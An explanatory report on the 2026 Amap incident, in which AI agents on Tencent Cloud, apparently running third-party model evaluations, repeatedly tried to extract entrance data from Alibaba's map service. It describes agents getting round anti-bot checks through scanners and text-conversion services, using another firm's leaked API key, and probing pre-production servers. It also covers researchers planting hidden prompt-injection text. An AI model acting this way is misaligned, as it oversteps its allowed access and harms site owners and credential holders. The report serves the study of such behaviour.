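# Tencent's tighter network access controls and monitoring for AI agents after the Amap incident of 2026

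## AI agents, web access and the two companies

Between 28 September and 8 October 2026, AI agents running on the cloud platform of the Chinese technology company Tencent made more than 2,600 attempts to extract data from Amap, the map service of its rival Alibaba. *We found a Chinese fleet* (Eicher, Elasky and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI-safety research group Swarmchasers, presented the evidence on 14 October. The report uses "fleet" to mean agents that run in parallel with no sign of working together. Two days later, Tencent said that the agents came from tests of other developers' models and that it was strengthening its network access controls and agent monitoring (*China’s Tencent says AI agents showed unintended browsing behaviour*, Reuters, in The Straits Times, 2026).

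### What an AI agent is

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions, such as opening web pages or running code, to finish a task. The programmer Simon Willison gives a shorter definition in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition* (2025): "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal."

An AI agent works in a loop. Suppose the task is to find out which entrance of a zoo most visitors navigate to. The model writes a request for an action, such as opening a web address. Ordinary software around the model, which engineers call the harness, carries out the request and adds the result to the running transcript. The model then reads the transcript, including its own earlier steps, and writes the next request. The loop repeats until it meets a stopping condition, usually an answer or a limit on the number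 of steps. Verbs like "choose" and "try" are shorthand for this computation. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) includes the same caution in its survey of 30 widely used agents.

A chatbot produces text for a person to use, while an agent acts directly on other people's computers. Staufer and colleagues counted a system as an agent only if it could reliably make at least three tool calls on its own from a high-level instruction, and could change things on a computer as well as talk. Some products combine the two, since the same chat window may offer both plain conversation and a research mode that works alone for a long stretch. Agents are often more likely to comply with harmful requests than the same models are in a chat, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), so a model's good conduct as a chatbot is not enough,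 and the tools and surroundings need safe design too.

### Why a blocked request leads to another attempt

When a website refuses an agent, the loop returns the refusal to the model as more text. The page may show a puzzle, a login form or nothing at all. With the task unfinished and a failed route in the transcript, the model is quite likely to try another route, such as a stored copy of the page or a translation service that fetches the page and passes it on. This can happen without any instruction to get round the block, as long as the instructions ask for an answer and don't say which methods are off limits.

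Training probably encourages this behavior too. One common method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, refines a model by checking its output against an objective criterion such as a correct answer. If the check covers only the answer, a run that gets around an obstacle scores better than one that stops and reports it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the general problem goal misspecification, meaning that the stated objective is an imperfect proxy for what the developer wanted.

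The web itself adds some confusion. Many sites publish a file called robots.txt that lists which pages automated visitors should leave alone, but compliance is voluntary. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) criticises the current arrangement, in which agents have to attempt access and guess what a failure means. It proposes a richer file, agents.txt, in which a site would state separate terms for a personal assistant, a paying subscriber and a program collecting training data. The server would enforce those terms by checking how each visitor identifies itself. Unclear signals explain why an agent would try a second time, but they are a poor explanation for twenty attempts or for switching to somebody else's credentials.

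### Why a company tests other developers' models on the web

An evaluation tests what a model can do or how it behaves, and for web browsing it is usually a list of questions whose answers are hard to find and easy to check. *BrowseComp-ZH* (2025), a test for the Chinese web, has 289 questions across 11 subject areas. It starts with a short fact, such as a date or a proper name, and builds a question around it that takes several steps of searching to answer. *BrowseComp-ZH* tested more than 20 models and search systems, and the best as of April 2025, OpenAI's Deep Research, got 42.9% right. A similar test for Korean, *K-BrowseComp* (2026), also requires each answer to be unique, stay the same over time and rest on public text.

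The Amap questions only partly fit this pattern. "Which entrance do most people navigate to?" has a short answer that a grader can check quickly, but the answer can change with visitors' habits. It also comes from one company's navigation records, so an agent that cannot read Amap's page may find no other source, which puts unusual pressure on a single website.

A developer has several reasons to run rivals' models through such a test. A score is hard to interpret without other models' scores on the same questions. Companies also build products on other companies' models. DigiChina's *Lexicon* (2025) reports that Tencent's own agent toolkit, Youtu-Agent, runs on a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Staufer and colleagues found that 9 of the 30 agents they examined explicitly let the customer choose among models from different providers, and a firm selling such a product needs to know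 how each model behaves. Outside models can also help a company build its own. The Information reported in April 2026, citing two people with direct knowledge, that Tencent employees had used Claude, the model family of the American company Anthropic, to help evaluate and fine-tune Tencent's model Hy3.

### Sandboxes and proxies

Companies usually run tests like these in a sandbox, a restricted computing environment meant to limit what a program can reach, such as files, other machines or the internet. A browsing test requires internet access, so the operator has to allow some and control the traffic.

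One way to do that is to use a proxy, a server that relays requests and replies between the program in the sandbox and the website. Because all of this traffic passes through the proxy, the operator can record requests there and refuse some of them. Web traffic is normally encrypted, so a proxy that reads the contents as well as the destination must decrypt each message and encrypt it again before sending it on. Engineers call this a man-in-the-middle (MITM) proxy.

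One of the agents on Amap told Eicher and colleagues on 7 October that it was running in a restricted Tencent sandbox with no direct connection to the public internet, and that it connected through a MITM proxy. A model's account of itself is weak evidence, but this one agrees with earlier findings. In *We found a Chinese agent fleet*, Perez, Elasky and colleagues (2026) had already worked out from network records that the agents' code reached the outside from Tencent Cloud through a proxy with "hysandbox" in its name. This agreement adds less support than it seems to, since at least some of the agents had apparently come across that preliminary report by then.

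### Tencent and its Hunyuan unit

Tencent is a Hong Kong-listed social-media and gaming company. Its main product is WeChat, a multipurpose messaging app with more than 1 billion monthly users. Caixin's *In Depth* (2026) describes the company's all-out effort in March 2026 to catch up in agents after the open-source agent OpenClaw quickly became popular in China. Tencent released WorkBuddy, a version for businesses, and QClaw, a consumer product that connects OpenClaw to WeChat.

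Tencent Cloud and Tencent Hunyuan are the two parts of the company that matter for the Amap incident. Tencent Cloud rents out computing power and sells AI agents to businesses. It expanded its range of agents in June, while Tencent was spending heavily to help its chatbot Yuanbao catch up with products from ByteDance and Alibaba, according to Caixin's *Tencent Cloud Expands AI Agent Push as Yuanbao Races to Catch Rivals* (2026). A request from a Tencent Cloud address could come from Tencent or from anyone renting a server there. Tencent Hunyuan is the company's AI unit and also the name of its family of models, with "Hy" used as the short form for recent ones. *2025WAIC丨腾讯AI应用全景图亮相,混元3D世界模型首发即开源* (李, 2025), a report for the Chinese news site Huanqiu, describes the Hunyuan models as the core engine of Tencent's AI products. The Hunyuan unit responded on the company's behalf in October, on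 its X account.

### Alibaba, Amap and the value of map data

Alibaba competes with Tencent in AI through its Qwen models and owns Amap, which Chinese users know as Gaode. Alibaba, using data from the firm QuestMobile, says Amap has nearly 1 billion monthly active users. *高德全面接入通义大模型,推出首个地图AI原生Agent* (李, 2025) reported in August 2025 that Amap handles hundreds of billions of location requests a day.

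Data on roads and buildings is the cheaper part of such a service. Amap also holds opening hours, customer ratings and a record of where people go. The same Huanqiu article gives the example of a user who wants a Zhejiang-style restaurant near Hangzhou's West Lake, with children's meals, a rating above 4.5 and a metro station within a kilometre. Whoever answers that request has considerable influence over where the family spends its money. *打造AI智能导览助手*, by a developer writing as 进哥聊编程 (2026), makes the broader point that maps have grown from navigation tools into an entry point for everyday services. Figures on which gate people use are a small part of this, but a rival could not collect them with a survey car, because they come from the enormous number of people who use Amap to reach their destinations.

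That essay was an entry in a contest run by Tencent's mapping platform for developers. Tencent therefore competes in maps as well as in AI, so repeated requests from its cloud to Amap raise a question about motive that the same requests from a university would not.

### How Amap lets people and programs in

People reach Amap through its app and public web pages. Programs are supposed to use an application programming interface, or API, a set of rules for requesting data from other software. Developers need an API key, a credential that identifies their program and lets it request data. The provider can use the key to count requests and cut off abusers. Amap pairs its keys with security codes and recommends that developers keep those codes on their own servers once a product is live. Some developers leave both the key and the security code in code they publish, where anyone can copy them.

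Websites use anti-bot protection to tell automated visitors from people and block them. A site can check the network address a request comes from and its user-agent string, a line of text that gives the browser's name and version. It can also require a login or a puzzle known as a CAPTCHA. Another method is to send the visitor's browser a small program that must run properly and return a token before the site sends any data. Alibaba has software libraries that generate such tokens. More recent research, such as *FP-Agent* (2026), tries to recognise AI browsing agents by their fingerprint, the combination of small technical traits that distinguishes one kind of visitor from another.

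Agent developers do not make this sorting easy. Of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues examined, 7 publish stable user-agent strings and address ranges that websites can use to verify them. Another 6 explicitly present themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser on an ordinary connection, and only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signs its requests cryptographically. One product, Browser Use, advertises its ability to bypass anti-bot systems. The search company Perplexity argues that an assistant fetching a page for a user works just like a human assistant, and so need not follow rules written for crawlers, the programs that collect pages in bulk. Amazon disagreed and threatened legal action over Perplexity's Comet browser, which did not identify itself as an agent. Perplexity's argument has some force when one person wants one page, but much less when a company runs many agents at once for a test.

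### Three events that are easy to confuse

News reports of "rogue" agents tend to run together three events that differ in who is harmed and in what would have prevented them.

An agent leaves its sandbox when it reaches something the operator meant to keep out of reach, such as files on the host machine or a forbidden address, which means the operator's own controls have failed. In the Amap incident, the agents had a path to the web because their task required one, so whether they left the sandbox in this sense depends on which addresses Tencent meant the proxy to allow. Their use of urlquery.net, a public security scanner that opens web pages on request, makes the question harder to answer. The agents packed small programs into web addresses, and the scanner's browser ran them on a stranger's machine while the agents themselves stayed where they were.

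The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines hacking as using a flaw in a program or network to get in without permission, to take data or stop things working. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, earlier in 2026. Reuters judged the Amap activity less egregious than that hack.

Bypassing a website's limits on automated visitors is less serious than entering a private account or a closed server without permission. An agent that fetches a stored copy of a public page, or sends its request through a relay, ignores the owner's terms on who may visit or how often, but it reads only what anyone with a browser could read.

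Most of what the agents did on Amap was of this last kind. Сизов (2026), in *Дослідники в США відстежують китайський «флот агентів» зі штучним інтелектом*, a Ukrainian version of an early TechCrunch story, said they seemed to have done nothing worse than skirt Alibaba's API rules. That was a fair reading in the first week of October, but the full report a week later also describes requests made with one company's leaked key and security code, and attempts to get data from Alibaba's pre-production servers, which are not for public use. Using a leaked key means using permission that Amap gave to someone else. Although this exploits no flaw in Amap's software, it is much closer to a break-in than reading a cached page is.

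## What the agents did on Amap, 28 September to 8 October

### The question about entrances

The researchers never saw the instructions the agents received, and worked out the task from the programs the agents wrote. DoNews' *论人情世故，腾讯这批闯祸的Agent上大分了* gives the question roughly as which entrance most people go to when they use Amap to navigate to a place, and what share of them go there. Each run dealt with one place, such as Chengdu's panda base, Chaoyang Park in Beijing, the Guangdong Museum, Wuhan Botanical Garden or Tongren Hospital.

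For Chengdu Zoo, DoNews reports 71% for the north gate, 23% for the east gate and 6% for the southeast gate, so a correct reply would be "the north gate, 71%". Perez and colleagues logged a run in which an agent read out the zoo's percentages on 4 October. The percentages cover only people who navigated there with Amap, so they exclude a family that arrives by tour bus without opening the app. They also don't include a headcount.

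The figures are on the zoo's public Amap page, where anyone with a browser can find them in a few seconds. *腾讯云上的智能体，被曝“越狱”2600余次探测高德地图* (2026), from the news site 观察者网 (Guancha), makes the same point and calls the tasks quite ordinary.

Some runs had a slightly different question. One agent tried to confirm how many entrance labels Amap shows for a scenic spot, and the answer was six. DoNews also mentions traces of a 30 September task about a cancer-statistics website.

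### What the agents tried after Amap refused them

Amap checks that a visitor is running a real browser and adds a CAPTCHA when traffic looks automated. The agents' own tools failed these checks, so their routine requests returned no data.

According to the Reuters story in The Straits Times, the agents then tried public web tools that can open pages and run code, requests sent through other websites, and Amap keys and security codes they found in public software code. In some runs they looked for cached copies of the page, and in others they tried Alibaba's development and pre-production addresses.

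The researchers decoded 426 programs. 观察者网 reports that about 190 of them mention Alibaba's anti-bot software, which protects Amap, and 182 mention the security tokens it generates. A mention is not always an attempt to defeat the protection, but some programs did try to interfere with the tokens. The researchers found no evidence that this worked.

Exposed keys appear in only seven scan reports. The most detailed account of them is in 钛媒体's *为了查“公园哪个门人最多”，一批腾讯AI智能体，在高德上折腾了11天* (2026), from the outlet known in English as TMTPost. It describes three requests about one park, Lizhi Park, each with a different set of credentials:

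- Amap's own public web key had used up its quota.
- Amap refused a key from a 2022 tutorial.
- Another company's leaked key and security code worked, and returned the park's details, photos and entrance locations.

观察者网 confirms that one set of credentials returned real data about a place. If 钛媒体's list is complete, the agent used another company's credentials and got entrance locations, but not the entrance share it needed. The researchers could not tell who paid for those requests, or whether the task's instructions allowed the agent to use keys found online.

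Another 57 scan reports, covering 30 places and four host machines, involve the development and pre-production addresses. An agent could have found some of these addresses through public sources, according to 观察者网, and the researchers could not establish whether the servers returned anything useful. 钛媒体 reports that one of the four hosts resolved to a network range that Alibaba uses internally. Trying to reach that host is more troubling than requesting a public page, even if the server returned nothing.

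The exposed keys and test addresses together account for little more than 2% of the recorded attempts, if each scan report counts as one attempt, but they are the hardest part of the agents' activity to defend. A person with knowledge of the matter told the Chinese business daily 每日经济新闻 (*研究报告称大批AI智能体“盯上”高德地图*, 2026) that the agents had behaved normally and had not tried to attack or hack. The evidence so far shows no sign of a break-in, but using another firm's leaked security code is hard to call normal.

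### How many attempts there were

News reports give totals for the incident ranging from under 2,000 to more than 35,000. The totals differ mostly because they cover different things and different dates.

| Figure | What it counts | Period | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,810 | Scan reports, on 213 places | 4 October only | Perez and colleagues |
| 2,599 | Submissions to the scanner involving Amap's web domains | 28 September to 5 October | DoNews, 每日经济新闻 |
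| At least 35,300 | Network requests sent to Amap | 28 September to 5 October | DoNews, 每日经济新闻 |
| More than 2,600 | Attempts to extract data | 28 September to 8 October | Eicher and colleagues |
| 2,818 | Recorded attempts | 28 September to 8 October | The Straits Times |

The figure of 35,300 requests is a fair measure of the traffic that Amap received through the scanner, but it overstates how often an agent tried something, because one submission can produce many requests. When an agent submits an address, the scanner's browser opens the page and also requests its scripts, images and data. In the last six hours of 28 September, for example, 20 submissions produced 1,833 requests to Amap. Over the period to 5 October, the average was about 14 requests per submission.

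The agents' activity varied widely from day to day. Perez and colleagues recorded the first 20 Amap reports, all about the Summer Palace in Beijing, at 20:57 UTC on 28 September, which was early morning on the 29th in China. There were 144 reports on nine places on 30 September, 67 on seven places on 1 October, none on 2 October and four on 3 October. On 4 October there were 1,810. Four to eight runs were usually active at once that day, with a peak of 14, and in the busiest hour they covered 51 places.

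These daily figures add up to about 2,050 by the end of 4 October. The total of 2,599 also includes scans from 5 October, but that probably doesn't explain the whole difference. DoNews describes a batch of 2,372 reports that the researchers had sorted by result, with a cutoff of 17:42 UTC on 4 October. That is already more than the daily figures add up to, so some of the counts must include kinds of scan that others leave out.

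The figures "more than 2,600" and 2,818 are compatible, since both cover the whole period and the second is more exact. If 2,818 and 2,599 are counts of the same thing, only 219 of the 2,818 attempts came after the count on 5 October.

The fleet stopped for a while that day. Perez and colleagues saw no labelled scans between 04:11 and 12:00 UTC. Most of the later scans concerned places that the agents had started work on but not finished, and four places were new. The fleet was still running on 6 October and, according to DoNews, was last active on 8 October.

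钛媒体 puts the number of places over the whole period at 216. This conflicts with the earlier figures, which give at least 217 (213 places on 4 October and four new ones the next day). Either way, the agents made about 13 attempts per place. 每日经济新闻 notes that the agents queried particular places and did not download map data in bulk. It adds that the researchers considered it typical of AI agents to query one place repeatedly, changing the method each time.

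All these totals probably understate what the agents did. The researchers drew mainly on the public log of one scanning service, so they would usually have missed any attempt that didn't go through it.

### What came back

Most attempts failed. DoNews says that 45% of the batch of 2,372 reports ended at an Amap page that showed "no data" or a login wall instead of its contents. Another 24% were blank, 5% were CAPTCHA pages, and 13% showed a page that the agent had written itself.

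DoNews reports that 1,676 of the attempts received a direct response with a code beginning with 2, which web servers use for success. This figure also overstates the agents' success, because the code means only that the server returned something, and much of what it returned was CAPTCHA pages. It isn't quite clear whether the figure counts submissions or single requests, although the preliminary report's table of activity suggests submissions.

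The researchers saw five runs that obtained entrance shares. The preliminary report dates two of them to 4 October, for Chengdu Zoo and one other place, and describes three more over the following two days:

- Beijing Wildlife Park, where the main gate had 26%.
- World Park in Beijing, where the east gate had 41% and the south gate 25%.
- The Shanghai Museum, early on 6 October. Perez and colleagues attribute this run to the fleet only by inference, because it carried neither of the usual identifying marks.

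According to 钛媒体, all five came through a third-party service that turns web pages into plain text. This route was among the mildest and required no key. On 4 October the agents used the service only 14 times, for seven places, compared with 1,810 scans that day. Most runs apparently never tried it, although it is the only route known to have produced the answer.

A working method could still spread. The first new program after the pause on 5 October was nearly a copy of one that had read out an answer the day before. Perez and colleagues found other programs that the agents had copied from one place to another, always after the scanner had published the original. An agent could have found the earlier program in the public log, so the copying doesn't show that the agents were in contact with each other.

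Eicher and colleagues write that the agents' attempts to get past anti-bot protections sometimes succeeded, while Reuters reports that the researchers found no evidence of a breach of Amap's main anti-bot safeguards. Both statements can be true, because an agent that gets the page's text from an intermediary has bypassed the protection in practice, even though Amap's own checks still work and would block the same agent if it connected directly. The researchers also found no evidence that the agents had entered Amap's internal systems or broken out of Tencent's sandbox. 钛媒体 says the agents connected through the operator's own proxy throughout.

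The researchers could not determine whether any agent read the returned data or completed its task. The scanner's log can show that a page contained the zoo's percentages and that a program passed them on, but the researchers could not see what the agent did next inside the sandbox.

One message hints that the five successes are an undercount. On 7 October, the agent that had asked about entrance labels told the researchers that its task was complete and that their data matched "our independent channel". If that was accurate, the agent already had the answer from a source the researchers had not seen. It may equally have said this just to end the conversation, and the public record does not show which explanation is right.

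## How researchers traced the agents and talked to them, 3 to 14 October

### A spike in a public log

The investigation began at AI Swarm Dynamics, a hackathon that AI Digest and Grove Research opened on 3 October. Most participants had never met. According to FintecDaily's *腾讯云被曝出现智能体越界事件，偷偷爬了高德11天* (2026), they had signed up to build tools for analysing the Hugging Face hack. One of them had already written software that collected and sorted the public log of urlquery.net, the security scanner. The team counted how often the scanner had opened each website, and Amap came first for 4 October.

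The team was looking in a likely place, although 钛媒体 calls the discovery pure chance. Agents often use the scanner urlquery to load pages they can't reach directly, and urlquery publishes a record of each visit. The same kind of monitoring had earlier exposed long-running activity by OpenAI's agents, according to a TechCrunch story of 5 October that appears in Slashdot's *Researchers Are Tracking a Chinese AI 'Agent Fleet'* (2026). TechCrunch added that agents tend to reuse the same techniques and do little to hide.

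The team publishes as Swarmchasers. Its three project leads are Jonathan Elsworth Eicher, Ethan Elasky and Rowan Howard-Jones. 每日经济新闻 identifies Elasky as the chief executive of Palaestra Research and Eicher as a co-founder of the Antimemetics Institute, both AI-safety nonprofits. The full report lists four more authors, two of them only as "ConcurrentSquared" and "Frank".

The team published its preliminary report on 4 October, while the agents were still running, without first notifying Tencent. Earlier notice might have let the company stop the agents sooner, and would have given outsiders a date by which Tencent certainly knew about the problem. They still have no such date. The team sent Tencent a list of questions before releasing the full report on 14 October, but 观察者网 says it had received no formal reply by publication.

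### What links the agents to Tencent

The researchers began tracing the agents by looking at where their programs sent data. An agent that runs its program in a stranger's browser can't read the screen, so the program has to send the results somewhere. Some programs sent them to temporary inboxes on webhook.site, a service that gives anyone a web address and records whatever arrives there. By 5 October the researchers could inspect 17 of these inboxes, all created by Tencent Cloud machines with Hong Kong addresses.

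The inboxes show where the agents' code was running, because an agent is unlikely to collect its results in someone else's inbox. But anyone can rent a Tencent Cloud server, so the location doesn't establish whose agents they were.

The agents' own code sent some requests directly, without going through the scanner's browser. FintecDaily reports that every one of these requests carried a Via header, a line that a proxy adds to identify itself to the next server, and that the line ended in "hysandbox-ats". ATS stands for Apache Traffic Server, a free proxy program. The label suggests that the requests came from one operator's sandbox rather than from many unrelated customers of the same cloud. It does not identify the operator, because whoever sets up a proxy can enter any name in that field.

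A web certificate connects the name to Tencent. Browsers use certificates to verify a site's identity, and an applicant must prove control of the domain to get one. On 18 August, about six weeks before the first Amap scans, Tencent obtained a certificate for all addresses under hysandbox.tencent-cloud.com. The certificate is the strongest technical evidence because "hysandbox" is an unusual word and "hy" is Tencent's prefix for Hunyuan products. An impostor would have had to rent Tencent's servers and copy the name of an obscure Tencent system in case someone checked.

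Even so, the certificate shows only that the names match. The agents' traffic may not have passed through that domain. Cloud companies also host services for customers under the cloud company's domain, so "hysandbox" could in principle be a product that outsiders rent.

Two weaker clues also point to Tencent. Eicher and colleagues found that the agents' calendars suggest an East Asian time zone, which fits China but also many operators outside Tencent. The team also suspects a connection with Hy-LifeSearch, an internal Tencent search test. Tencent listed the test in the documentation for a preview of its Hy4 model in late August, a month before the Amap scans. The test's name would suit questions about zoo gates and hospital entrances, but Tencent has not published the questions, so the connection remains a guess.

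The combined technical evidence leaves little doubt that the agents ran on Tencent's infrastructure. Tencent probably operated them too, but the technical evidence can't prove it. On 15 October, 每日经济新闻 wrote that the agents came from Tencent, while FintecDaily warned that the evidence did not prove Tencent operated them. The Straits Times wrote of "infrastructure it linked to Tencent Cloud". The conclusion that Tencent operated the agents depends on statements, first from a person close to Tencent and then from Tencent itself on 16 October.

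There was also some early confusion between the sandbox and the models inside it. On 7 October, Downing (2026) reported in *AI agent fleet likely from Chinese firm Tencent pulled data* that the proxy's name pointed to Tencent's Hunyuan models. The name is a clue to who built the sandbox, but it doesn't establish which models were inside. A sandbox can hold any company's model, and a company that tests several models will probably use the same sandbox for all of them.

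### Hidden text and about ten replies

About two days after the preliminary report came out, the researchers found a code comment, a note for human readers that a computer ignores, in one of the agents' inboxes. It contained the word "fleet", which the team had introduced for these agents only days before. At least one agent had probably read the report. An agent searching for ways to read Amap's entrance data could easily have come across a new web page on that subject. 钛媒体 notes that the team could not be entirely sure who had left the message.

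The researchers then added a passage to the report's web page. They made the text white and placed it outside the visible area, so that people would not notice it but an agent fetching the page would still receive it. The passage advertised a free service that could obtain Amap data by passing requests to an agent that could operate a computer. The researchers ran the service themselves, with help from an agent based on Anthropic's Claude.

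Security researchers call this technique prompt injection, in which text on a web page steers an agent that reads it. The team's use of it was fairly benign, and they asked the agents to leave keys and passwords out of their replies. But someone with worse intentions could have planted the same kind of offer.

About ten messages arrived. FintecDaily reports that they were there the next morning, but 钛媒体 reports that the first came on the third night. They asked for entrance data on places such as Chengdu Zoo and Beijing's World Park, which the agents had already been looking up through the scanner. Any program that fetched the page could have written in, so the overlap in places is the main reason to think the senders belonged to the same group.

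Eicher and colleagues published part of one conversation. At 22:21 UTC on 7 October, they asked an agent which model it was and whether it was communicating with other agents. The agent replied just under seven minutes later but answered neither question. It said that it was an automated research agent, that its operator was checking a public fact about a scenic spot on Amap, and that nothing sensitive was involved.

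At 23:50 the researchers sent the answer the agent wanted and asked it to run some commands, including one that prints the operating system version and one that lists running programs. The agent thanked them and gave the short description of its Tencent sandbox and proxy. It declined, on security grounds, to give further details of programs, routes or network settings.

Most of the agents politely refused such commands. At least one described its surroundings as an evaluation sandbox or benchmark, while others denied this or said they were simply answering a user's question. One agent asked about Mochou Lake Park, received no reply for 45 minutes, and then got the data from a cached page on its own. Published lists of the successful runs don't include this park, so it may be a sixth success in addition to the five the researchers counted.

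A New York Times reporter also used the channel to ask about the agent's task and motives, according to the Central News Agency's *中國人工智慧加入「失控」大軍 騰訊AI被指越界操作* (2026), which draws on an account in the Hong Kong newspaper Ming Pao. After about an hour, the agent replied in Chinese and described itself as a single AI assistant, not a coordinated group. Another agent similarly told the researchers that it was one session, not the fleet they were investigating.

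These denials are very weak evidence of whether the agents worked together, because each run can draw only on its own transcript. Unless another run's messages appear there, the model will describe itself as alone, even if a hundred other copies are working on the same questions.

Several agents said in similar words that they were checking only public data. The researchers suspect that this wording came from the system prompt, the standing instructions an operator gives before every task, and they asked Tencent whether it did. If they are right, the operator had told the agents to stay with public data, and some runs used another company's leaked key anyway. An agent might count a key in public code as public data, which would make the instruction a poor safeguard. If the researchers are wrong, the wording may just be how this kind of model reassures a stranger.

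Eicher and colleagues believe this was the first time an outside party had communicated with a running group of rogue agents.

### Which models these were

Many of the agents called themselves Claude, and some said they were running in Claude Code, Anthropic's harness for programming work. The agents often put short tags in their code, and 钛媒体 reports that 19% of these tags contained "claude". Eicher and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the agents were probably mistaken about being Claude.

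A model's statement about its own identity is weak evidence because the model has no way to look up what it is. It produces the name like the rest of its text, by continuing a transcript with likely words. A developer can train a model to give the right name or put the name in the system prompt. Otherwise, the answer depends on the training data, and the web now contains a lot of text in which an assistant introduces itself as Claude or ChatGPT. Some developers also train their models on other models' answers, and a model trained this way can pick up the other model's name as well as its style.

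The harness is another possible source of error. Claude Code's standing instructions tell the model that it is Claude, and users can connect other developers' models to Claude Code. If one of those models identified itself as Claude, it would be repeating its instructions.

The tags probably have the same origin as the statements, so they shouldn't be counted as separate evidence. Eicher and colleagues found that Claude tends to write its name in tags only after naming itself earlier in the same conversation. If other models do the same, one early mistake about the name would produce both the tag and the later claim. Only 19% of the tags include the name, although a model has no particular reason to sign its code.

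The researchers also compared the style of the agents' code with that of known models. The closest matches were Tencent's Hy4 and the GLM models from the Chinese developer Zhipu. Style is less likely than a name to be wrong by accident, because it comes from many small habits, such as how a program names its variables. But a close match does not prove which model wrote the code, because the comparison may not have included that model, and models trained on similar data write similar code.

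The result is awkward for Tencent, which denies that its Hunyuan models were involved, but it doesn't contradict that denial. The comparison did not distinguish Hy4 from GLM, which would be a third-party model for Tencent. The agents also may not have all used the same model. An evaluation of outside models would normally include several, and Claude could have been among them, since an earlier report said Tencent employees had used it in evaluation work. No public evidence establishes which models these were.

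A wrong name in the training data or the instructions is enough to explain what the researchers saw. They report no sign that the model had the correct name available and gave another one, so FintecDaily goes too far in describing the agents as actively lying about their identity and even disguising themselves strategically.

### Why the researchers wrote "fleet" and not "swarm"

The researchers use "swarm" only for agents that explicitly coordinate. Their main comparison was the Hugging Face hack. In that case, according to 观察者网, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other set up an unauthorised channel through a shared software repository, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

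The team found no evidence that the agents on Amap coordinated in real time, although they behaved alike. Eicher and colleagues attributed the similarity to shared goals and presumably shared architectures. They also found that the agents seemed to receive the same inputs.

Calling the agents a swarm or a fleet affects how readers understand the incident and what a remedy would have to do. Cutting the links between agents might break up a swarm, but it would not affect a fleet, because each run in a fleet reaches the leaked keys or the translation service by itself.

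The finding is limited because the researchers could see the agents' public traces but not the inside of the sandbox, so they would have missed a shared file there. Copying programs from the scanner's log can also pass methods from one run to the next, even though it isn't explicit coordination.

### The account from a person close to Tencent

Before the full report came out, a person close to Tencent with direct knowledge of the matter told the researchers that the agents belonged to a temporary project in which an evaluation research team was testing how well third-party models browse the web and answer questions. The team was separate from the one that develops Hunyuan, the person said, and the agents did not use Hunyuan models. The person also said that the project had ended and that an internal review had found no evidence that the agents had worked together against a particular platform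 or that any outside system had been broken into.

每日经济新闻 says that its own source, also anonymous, confirmed the account. The two sources may be the same person, and anyone close to Tencent has an interest in downplaying the episode.

However, the agents' behaviour supports the central claim. Each run looked for one fact about one place, and 钛媒体 points out that some programs accepted cached pages up to 30 days old. A company trying to copy a rival's map data would want many fresh figures, while a test requires only a figure that matches the answer sheet.

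The "hysandbox" name fits less well with the account of a team separate from Hunyuan. But large companies share internal systems, so an evaluation team could well have borrowed a sandbox that the Hunyuan unit had built, and Eicher and colleagues claim only that the sandbox is consistent with Hunyuan's infrastructure. If the questions came from Hy-LifeSearch, the evaluation team would have borrowed those too. That would be normal when comparing outside models with one's own, but it would make the two teams less separate than the anonymous account suggests.

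The account is also vague about how the project ended. FintecDaily reported that it stopped after the incident became public, while the other Chinese reports say only that it had ended. The agents continued for about four days after the preliminary report, until 8 October. Tencent may have learned of the problem and shut them down, or the test may have run out of questions.

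## What Tencent said on 16 October

On 16 October, Tencent answered the researchers in a short post on X from the account of its Hunyuan unit. This was two days after the full report and twelve days after the preliminary one. Reuters had published a story about the post by 15:43 Beijing time.

### The wording

The key sentence of the post is the headline of a TechRadar article by Amir (2026), *'Some agents exhibited unintended web-browsing behavior'*. DoNews has the fullest text, in a Chinese version of four sentences. In English they come to roughly this:

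- The activity came from evaluations of third-party models and not from Tencent Hunyuan.
- Some agents browsed the web in unintended ways during these evaluations, but Tencent checked and found no evidence of a deliberate targeted attack or of joint action.
- Tencent attaches great importance to these findings.
- Tencent is strengthening its control of network access and its ability to monitor agents.

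The Chinese version is probably a translation, and its one important difference from the English reports is that it adds the word "attack" to Tencent's denial. According to The Straits Times, Tencent found no evidence of "deliberate targeting or coordination". The added word makes the denial narrower, because a company can choose a rival's website to test without attacking it.

### Why the Chinese reports disagree

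X is blocked in mainland China, so most readers there learned of the post from news sites, several of which garbled it.

Some reports attributed the statement to the wrong part of Tencent. At 17:16 on 16 October, 凤凰网科技 (2026), the technology desk of the Chinese news site Phoenix, credited it to Tencent Cloud in *腾讯云声明*. An item from the technology site IT之家, which Sina (2026) carried the next day as *腾讯云回应AI智能体“越狱”探测高德地图*, did the same and dated the statement 17 October. The two reports share whole sentences and mistakes, so they count as one piece of evidence. Both call the man-in-the-middle proxy a man-in-the-middle AI agent, an easy mistake in Chinese, where one word can mean either "proxy" or "agent". Both also describe the agents' webhook.site inboxes as email accounts. Reuters and the newspaper 新京报 (Beijing News) named Tencent Hunyuan as the source.

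新京报 made a different mistake in *智能体试图绕过限制访问高德地图信息？腾讯回应* (韦英姿, 2026), which reported that the activity came from evaluations of third-party models and "not Tencent Cloud". Reuters, Phoenix and DoNews all report that Tencent denied a link to Hunyuan. Their version is also more plausible, because a denial about Tencent Cloud would have contradicted the strongest evidence in the case, the network records, which leave little doubt that the evaluation ran there.

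Phoenix and IT之家 also wrote that Tencent had called the incident an accident. In the fuller text, Tencent used "unintended" only for the way some agents browsed, not for the rest of the incident, such as the choice of questions and the design of the sandbox.

### "Evaluations of third-party models"

This is the best-supported claim in the post. It matches what a person close to Tencent had already told the researchers, and the agents' narrow questions look like test items. In the post, Tencent also publicly gave an explanation that had previously come only from anonymous sources.

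Tencent does not explicitly say in the Chinese text that it ran the evaluations itself, but the rest of the post implies it, because Tencent had reviewed what the agents did and was changing the controls around them. Reuters read the post as an acknowledgement of rogue behavior by AI agents, apparently the first by a major Chinese company.

"Third-party" means that other developers built the models, but the organisation running the test is still responsible for it, because it chooses the questions, writes the instructions and decides what the sandbox can reach. DoNews similarly says that an evaluator controls only the sandbox and its internet access, not the model itself. The developers share some responsibility because their training shaped how the models react to a refusal.

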